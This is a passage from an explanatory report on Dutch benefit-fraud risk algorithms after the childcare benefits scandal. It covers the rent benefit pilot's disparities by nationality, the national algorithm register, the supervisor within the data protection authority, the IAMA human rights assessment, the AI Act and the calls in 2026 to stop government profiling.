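In her letter of 26 November 2021 van Huffelen also described a successor, the treatment-choice model (*behandelkeuzemodel*). Toeslagen had started developing it in 2020 and decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff chose the indicators from experience. One was a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which could mean the applicant did not know what amount to enter. An application needed to meet only one indicator to be eligible for manual review. The indicators had no variable weights, and the model did not learn from past cases.

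Under the new procedure, unlike under the old model, the official would know why the model had picked an application and would tell the applicant. It also allowed for help, such as personal guidance or a letter pointing out a possible mistake, as well as corrections and reclaims.

Van Huffelen told parliament that Toeslagen had decided in September 2021 to test the model on 500 rent benefit applications, and promised to inform parliament before the model went into regular use. The figure of 500 was wrong. According to an internal note of May 2024, published with the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025), the pilot covered 150 applications and ran from April to December 2021. Applicants and officials liked knowing the reason for a check and being able to discuss it by telephone. But these conversations took time, and payments continued meanwhile, which increased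 any amount that later had to be repaid.

### IGB-Huur

The rent benefit model that Toeslagen introduced in 2025 developed directly from the treatment-choice model. It is called IGB-Huur, short for *Indicatiegericht Behandelen voor de Huurtoeslag* (roughly "indication-based handling of rent benefit"). One ministry note gives "treatment-choice model" as its former name, while another describes IGB-Huur as the first product of that model. In the meantime, Toeslagen could check rent benefit at the advance-payment stage only through random samples.

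By 2024 nobody had tested the indicators statistically. Toeslagen could only learn whether the model disadvantaged certain groups by trying it on real applicants, and each way of doing that had a drawback. If it only selected files, it would learn who was overrepresented but not whether the indicators found errors. If it reviewed the files without correcting the benefits, nobody would lose money, but officials would knowingly leave incorrect payments in place. If it also corrected the benefits, it would get the best evidence, but people might have to repay money because of a selection that later proved discriminatory. The ministry chose this full procedure, with an evaluation halfway through.

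The second pilot covered 2,400 files over seven months. The model's criteria selected two thirds of them, and the rest were a random sample for comparison. The criteria did not include nationality or other personal characteristics. Even so, the interim evaluation of September 2024 found that the selection included too many young people, single people without children, people with a high rent relative to their income and people without Dutch nationality.

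| | All rent benefit recipients | Selected by the pilot's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 86% | 76% |
| Other EU nationality | 5% | 10% |
| Other nationality | 9% | 14% |

On these figures, the criteria selected people without Dutch nationality at almost twice the rate of Dutch nationals. The old model selected them at about six times the rate, though that figure covers different recipients and years. The ministry could not yet tell whether there was a valid reason for the disparity. One possible cause is the criterion that counted repeated attempts to enter the rent, since Toeslagen's staff had long reported that foreign applicants struggled with the forms.

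Toeslagen continued the pilot and postponed the final benefit decisions for all 2,400 people, so that it could still reverse corrections if the selection proved unlawful. It also monitored the remaining selections and began to examine each criterion separately.

In May 2025 the ministry reduced the nine criteria to two: the applicant owns the home, or someone with a relationship to the applicant lives at the same address but is missing from the household on the application. Both bear directly on entitlement, because homeowners cannot receive rent benefit and a partner's income counts. Both also led to corrections more often than random selection did. The ministry might add two criteria about large differences in the stated rent once staff had finished analysing them. It dropped the others because it either could not establish that they worked or no longer considered them useful, given the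 changes to rent benefit planned for 2026.

The ministry reported that the two remaining criteria showed no disproportionate representation and "no unexpected bias", but its notes do not include figures for each criterion. Experts from Utrecht University helped carry out an IAMA, the Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms, which found no high risk to human rights. Staff also updated a privacy risk analysis. In the same note, the ministry claims that the criteria involve no personal data. This cannot be right, because home ownership and relationships at an address are personal data about the applicant.

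On 19 May 2025 the State Secretary fulfilled van Huffelen's 2021 promise by informing parliament in a letter from the Ministry of Finance. Toeslagen was to start using the model in June and to keep selecting random files alongside it, to continue testing the accuracy of the criteria and their effect on different groups.

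## From the scandal to algorithm registers and supervision

Less than three months into her second post, van Huffelen explained her views on AI through her work on the scandal. On 30 March 2022 she spoke in Brussels at an event organised by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. In the published text, *Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel* (2022), she recalled meeting ten affected people every week as State Secretary for benefits. She attributed the harm to four factors:

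- discriminatory assumptions went into the risk assessment;
- the algorithm was biased, especially against women and people with an immigration background;
- no human checked the outcome;
- nobody listened to people who objected, and even the highest court ruled against them.

She called AI an "amplifier" that was part of the problem but not at its heart. This fits the limited overlap between the model's selections and the recognised victims. Her third factor is wrong, however, because officials decided every case they took from the model's list. This weakens one of her remedies, having a human decide wherever a system has a big influence on people, because Toeslagen already did that.

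She also proposed certifying all high-risk AI systems before use, though she personally wanted this for all AI systems. Her other proposals were impact assessments covering fundamental rights throughout a system's life, clear information for the people affected and a legal right to complain.

### Amnesty International's report and her reply

Amnesty International made the most detailed demands in *Xenophobic Machines*, published in October 2021. Amnesty based its analysis on the AP's investigation, parliamentary documents and correspondence with the government. It described the model as a small but important part of the scandal that had received too little attention.

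Amnesty argued that using citizenship as an indicator meant judging all foreigners by the behaviour of some, and that this amounted to racial profiling. It also objected to the secrecy. Officials did not know why the model had given someone a high score, so parents could not learn the reason or contest it. The model also learned from experience, so its workings changed without explicit programming. Toeslagen had not assessed the human rights risks beforehand, and no supervisor had a complete view.

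The charge of racial profiling goes further than the AP's conclusions. The AP found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. The term "black box" is also only partly accurate, because Toeslagen chose to hide the scores from the reviewing officials but its analysts could consult a scorecard.

Van Huffelen replied on 4 July 2022 in a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2022), the interior ministry.

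| Amnesty's demand | Van Huffelen's reply |
|---|---|
| A public register of government algorithms | Yes, but making it compulsory would require a law |
| Independent supervision with binding powers | A supervisor within the AP, with its tasks still to be settled |
| A compulsory human rights assessment | Algorithms must be tested; she would examine whether to make the IAMA compulsory |
| No black-box systems in high-risk settings | Restraint |
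| A ban on self-learning algorithms in decisions with major effects | Extra human control, and bans only in certain cases |
| A ban on nationality, ethnicity and their proxies in risk profiles for law enforcement | The existing legal test |
| Compensation for discriminatory selection by the model | Under study |

On compensation, she referred to the external investigation that de Vries had ordered into other uses of the scores. She conceded that people on low incomes, single people and people with another nationality could have had a greater chance of manual review without a sound basis for it.

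The difference on black boxes was small. Government guidelines already said that public bodies should in principle not use algorithms too complex to explain, at least where they had legal consequences or a considerable impact. But Van Huffelen kept an exception to openness that she had also used as State Secretary for benefits. Public bodies could withhold details that would help people evade checks. They would have to give reasons, and courts and supervisors would still have access.

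### Should the government ban self-learning systems?

Amnesty wanted to ban algorithms that keep learning while in use if their output affects people's rights. Van Huffelen wrote that algorithms that learn without human supervision, or recalibrate themselves on their own output, need extra attention. She relied on the proposed AI Act, which would require checks during development and after changes. Her example of a justified ban was social scoring, in which a government rates citizens' trustworthiness on a large scale based on their behaviour.

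The Toeslagen model provides partial evidence for each side. Officials reviewed the files that became its training examples, but this did not break the feedback loop, which counts against Van Huffelen's confidence in human control. However, staff had chosen the citizenship indicator themselves, and retraining later reduced its weight. A ban on learning would have left the most clearly discriminatory part of the model in place, possibly for longer.

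### Should the government ban nationality in risk profiles?

Van Huffelen wrote that not every distinction between people is discrimination. A risk profile may distinguish between them if it meets all of these conditions:

- it has a legitimate aim;
- it is a suitable means of achieving that aim;
- no less intrusive means would do (subsidiarity);
- the disadvantage is in proportion to the aim.

A distinction that fails one of them is discriminatory. Her summary leaves out the "very weighty reasons" that the European Court of Human Rights requires for distinctions by nationality, but she promised to promote the assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which is based on European human rights law.

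Amnesty objected that the government condemned racial profiling while still allowing ethnicity as a basis for suspicion in law enforcement. It wanted a clear, binding ban that also covered proxies. The history of the model is a good argument for a simple rule. A body that applies a balancing test to its own work can easily persuade itself that it has passed, and Toeslagen used the citizenship indicator for years before the AP found that it failed the existing test.

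The cabinet had rejected a broader ban before van Huffelen became responsible for digitalisation. In February 2021 Farid Azarkan of DENK and Steven van Weyenberg of D66, van Huffelen's party, proposed a motion to prohibit any direct or indirect use of nationality or ethnicity in risk profiling for law enforcement. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, advised against the motion in a letter she signed for herself and her colleagues at the justice ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2021). Van Huffelen did not sign the letter, although it cited a list of legal grounds for the Tax Administration's use of nationality that she and Vijlbrief had sent to parliament.

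Ollongren argued that a general ban went too far because it would endanger uses the law explicitly permits. It would also prevent public bodies from testing algorithms for discrimination, as Amsterdam had done with a system for detecting unlawful welfare payments, and from using profiles to find likely victims of human trafficking.

The last two objections have little force against Amnesty's version, which concerned only risk scores used to find potential suspects of crime or fraud. Legislators can forbid the use of nationality in a score and still allow auditors to compare the nationalities of the people selected, as the finance ministry did in 2022. Proxies are a harder problem because income, education and family situation all correlate with origin to some extent, so legislators would need to specify how strong a correlation to permit. Leaving nationality out did not prevent a disparity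 in Toeslagen's later rent benefit pilot.

### The algorithm register

Parliament had asked for an algorithm register before van Huffelen took up her second post. One motion, by Jesse Klaver, leader of the green party GroenLinks, is in the parliamentary file on the childcare benefits inquiry, which links the register directly to the scandal. Another motion asked for the register to be compulsory. Amsterdam, Utrecht and Rotterdam already had their own registers. Van Huffelen's role was to build a national register and agree with ministries, municipalities and executive agencies on how to describe their algorithms.

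The register went online in December 2022. In a later letter, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025) dated the launch to early 2022, but van Huffelen was still planning it when she replied to Amnesty in July 2022. Each entry gives an algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, its legal basis and the role of human staff. Public bodies write the entries themselves and sort their algorithms into three categories: A for high-risk AI systems, B for other "impactful" algorithms and C for algorithms published for other reasons. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken, whose documents describe these categories, had registered two algorithms in A, ten in B and nine in C.

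Registration was voluntary and slow. Members of parliament adopted a series of motions. In one, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, also of D66, asked central government to register new high-risk algorithms, test them against human rights and report on progress every year. In July 2023 the government promised that at least the high-risk algorithms would be in the register by 2025 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024).

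The register held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025, six months after van Huffelen left office, and 1,000 by September. These totals are a poor measure of completeness because nobody knows how many algorithms the register should contain. The Court of Audit, the independent body that examines government spending and performance, provided a better measure in October 2024, when it counted 433 AI systems that central government bodies were using or trying out and found only 5 per cent of them in the register.

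The tax and benefits offices were also slow to register their algorithms. In 2025 the Ministry of Finance reported that the Tax Administration had no algorithms in category A and 84 in category B. It had dealt with 39 of those 84 and published 35 register entries as a result. Toeslagen, the benefits office where the scandal began, did not plan to register its algorithms until 2026.

### The supervisor

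The coalition agreement of December 2021 promised an algorithm supervisor and legal checks of algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. Van Huffelen placed the supervisor within the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP). A new department there for coordinating algorithm supervision started work in January 2023 with a budget of €1 million for that year, due to rise to €3.6 million a year by 2026.

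The department identifies risks across sectors, brings other supervisors together, helps them interpret the rules in the same way, and publishes regular reports on AI and algorithm risks. It received no general power to approve or forbid government algorithms. The AP could already fine bodies that broke data protection law, as it did with the Tax Administration. Amnesty had asked for a supervisor that could hold designers and users of algorithms to account in binding decisions, and the new department's powers were much weaker than that.

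### The IAMA

The IAMA also predates van Huffelen's second post. Ollongren mentioned in her February 2021 letter that it was in preparation, and researchers at Utrecht University published it for the interior ministry that July.

The assessment is a structured discussion between the people involved in an algorithm, such as the manager who commissions it, data scientists, lawyers and the staff who will use it. They first discuss why they want the algorithm and whether they need one. They then examine the data, how the algorithm processes them and what staff will do with the output. In the final part, they identify the fundamental rights at stake, estimate how seriously the algorithm would affect those rights and ask whether it is effective, necessary and proportionate. They record their answers and may decide to change the plan or drop it.

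If Toeslagen had answered these questions in 2013, it would have had to explain why it needed the citizenship indicator. But the users also judge their own answers. In 2022 van Huffelen promised to examine whether the IAMA could be made compulsory. At the end of 2025 the interior ministry was still recommending it and exploring whether to make human rights assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm. A 2025 evaluation found that the assessments varied greatly in depth, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026).

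### Her aims for the AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so van Huffelen could only try to amend it. The proposal required providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to register those systems in an EU database. In her reply to Amnesty, she pointed out that the database would show which systems existed but not where they were used. She wanted users to register as well and to notify citizens, and she was looking into a right to complain.

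The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly met these aims. Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems, while private users generally do not have to. Organisations that use listed high-risk systems to make or support decisions about people must tell those people. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a supervisor, but the supervisor does not have to remedy the individual case. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. Most providers of such systems may check their own compliance, so her wish for certification went largely unfulfilled. The European Parliament had pressed for several of the same changes, so it is hard to say how much the Dutch government contributed.

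The Act originally required the main duties for high-risk systems to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as public benefits. In July 2026, the Dutch government still described the fundamental rights assessment as a coming obligation.

The Act also applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. A checklist of fixed criteria, such as the one Toeslagen now uses for rent benefit, probably falls outside that definition even though it selects people for checks. The Act therefore cannot replace a national register that covers simpler algorithms.

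### The Court of Audit and DUO

In May 2022 the Court of Audit published its tests of nine government algorithms. The tests covered responsibility for the algorithm, the quality of the model and data, privacy and IT security. Three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. Van Huffelen had been in her post for only four months, so the results are better evidence of the problem she took on than of her performance.

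The checks by DUO, the agency that pays student grants, are a harder test of the policy. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, and DUO used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile assigned risk by type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Students with a migration background were more likely to be checked, even though nationality was not a criterion. In 2024, DUO apologised for indirect discrimination.

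DUO had introduced the profile long before van Huffelen's policy, and the education minister was responsible for the agency. But DUO was still using the profile in 2023, when the register was online, the IAMA was available and the AP had begun its coordinating work. Investigative journalists exposed the problem that year. A register can help to expose such a profile only if the agency enters it, and a description of neutral-looking criteria does not show whom they select. Finding that out requires comparing the people selected with everyone who could have been selected.

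### The position in 2026

The register still has no statutory basis, so an organisation that leaves out an algorithm does not breach a legal duty to register it. Officials who explored introducing such a duty concluded in 2025 that it would slow the work down and require expensive supervision. That September Eddie van Marum, who by then held the digitalisation post, told parliament that he did not consider a duty appropriate for now. He preferred common standards that independent auditors could check, and asked the government's internal audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. These measures could improve the register.

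Central government has promised to register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026, according to the July 2026 letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat. By the same date, privacy statements must mention any automated risk selection that uses personal data. Parliament had also asked the government to tell people in the decision itself that such a selection had taken place and how they could object. The government was still waiting for a study of administrative law before deciding on this.

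The government asked the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission set up partly because of the scandal, to consider a ban on using ethnicity to combat fraud. In *Principes voor profilering* (May 2026), the commission questioned whether better safeguards were enough and called on the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling, not just profiling used to combat fraud. It recommended checking people at random or checking everyone.

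The commission argued that historical data reproduce earlier selective enforcement and that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. Profiling may weaken compliance, because people who don't fit the profile expect to escape a check. The commission also criticised van Huffelen's instruments. It called the register incomplete and dependent on what public bodies chose to enter and how they classified it. With the IAMA, each agency judges only its own algorithm, so nobody notices when several agencies keep selecting the same people. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants a central supervisor to examine each system before use, including whether it adds to this repeated selection.

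The point about accumulation is persuasive, because assessing a single algorithm cannot detect accumulation. The case for stopping everything is less conclusive. The two criteria that Toeslagen kept for rent benefit led to corrections more often than random selection, so at least some profiles find more errors per check. Random checks spread the burden more fairly, but in those cases they would disturb more people with correct applications for each error found. The commission accepted that stopping could be drastic for public bodies, but thought the risk of lasting harm and high compensation costs outweighed this.

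It repeated the advice in its final report in June, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). In *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), Beckerman asked the government on 10 June to carry out the recommendations on profiling. Amnesty had also hardened its position. It now wanted the government to ban all risk-profiling algorithms in government, and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, Van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026).

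The cabinet did not immediately take a position. In July the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026) told the senate that it would respond to the profiling report together with the final report. On 14 October the ministry's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026) still discussed the timing of that response.
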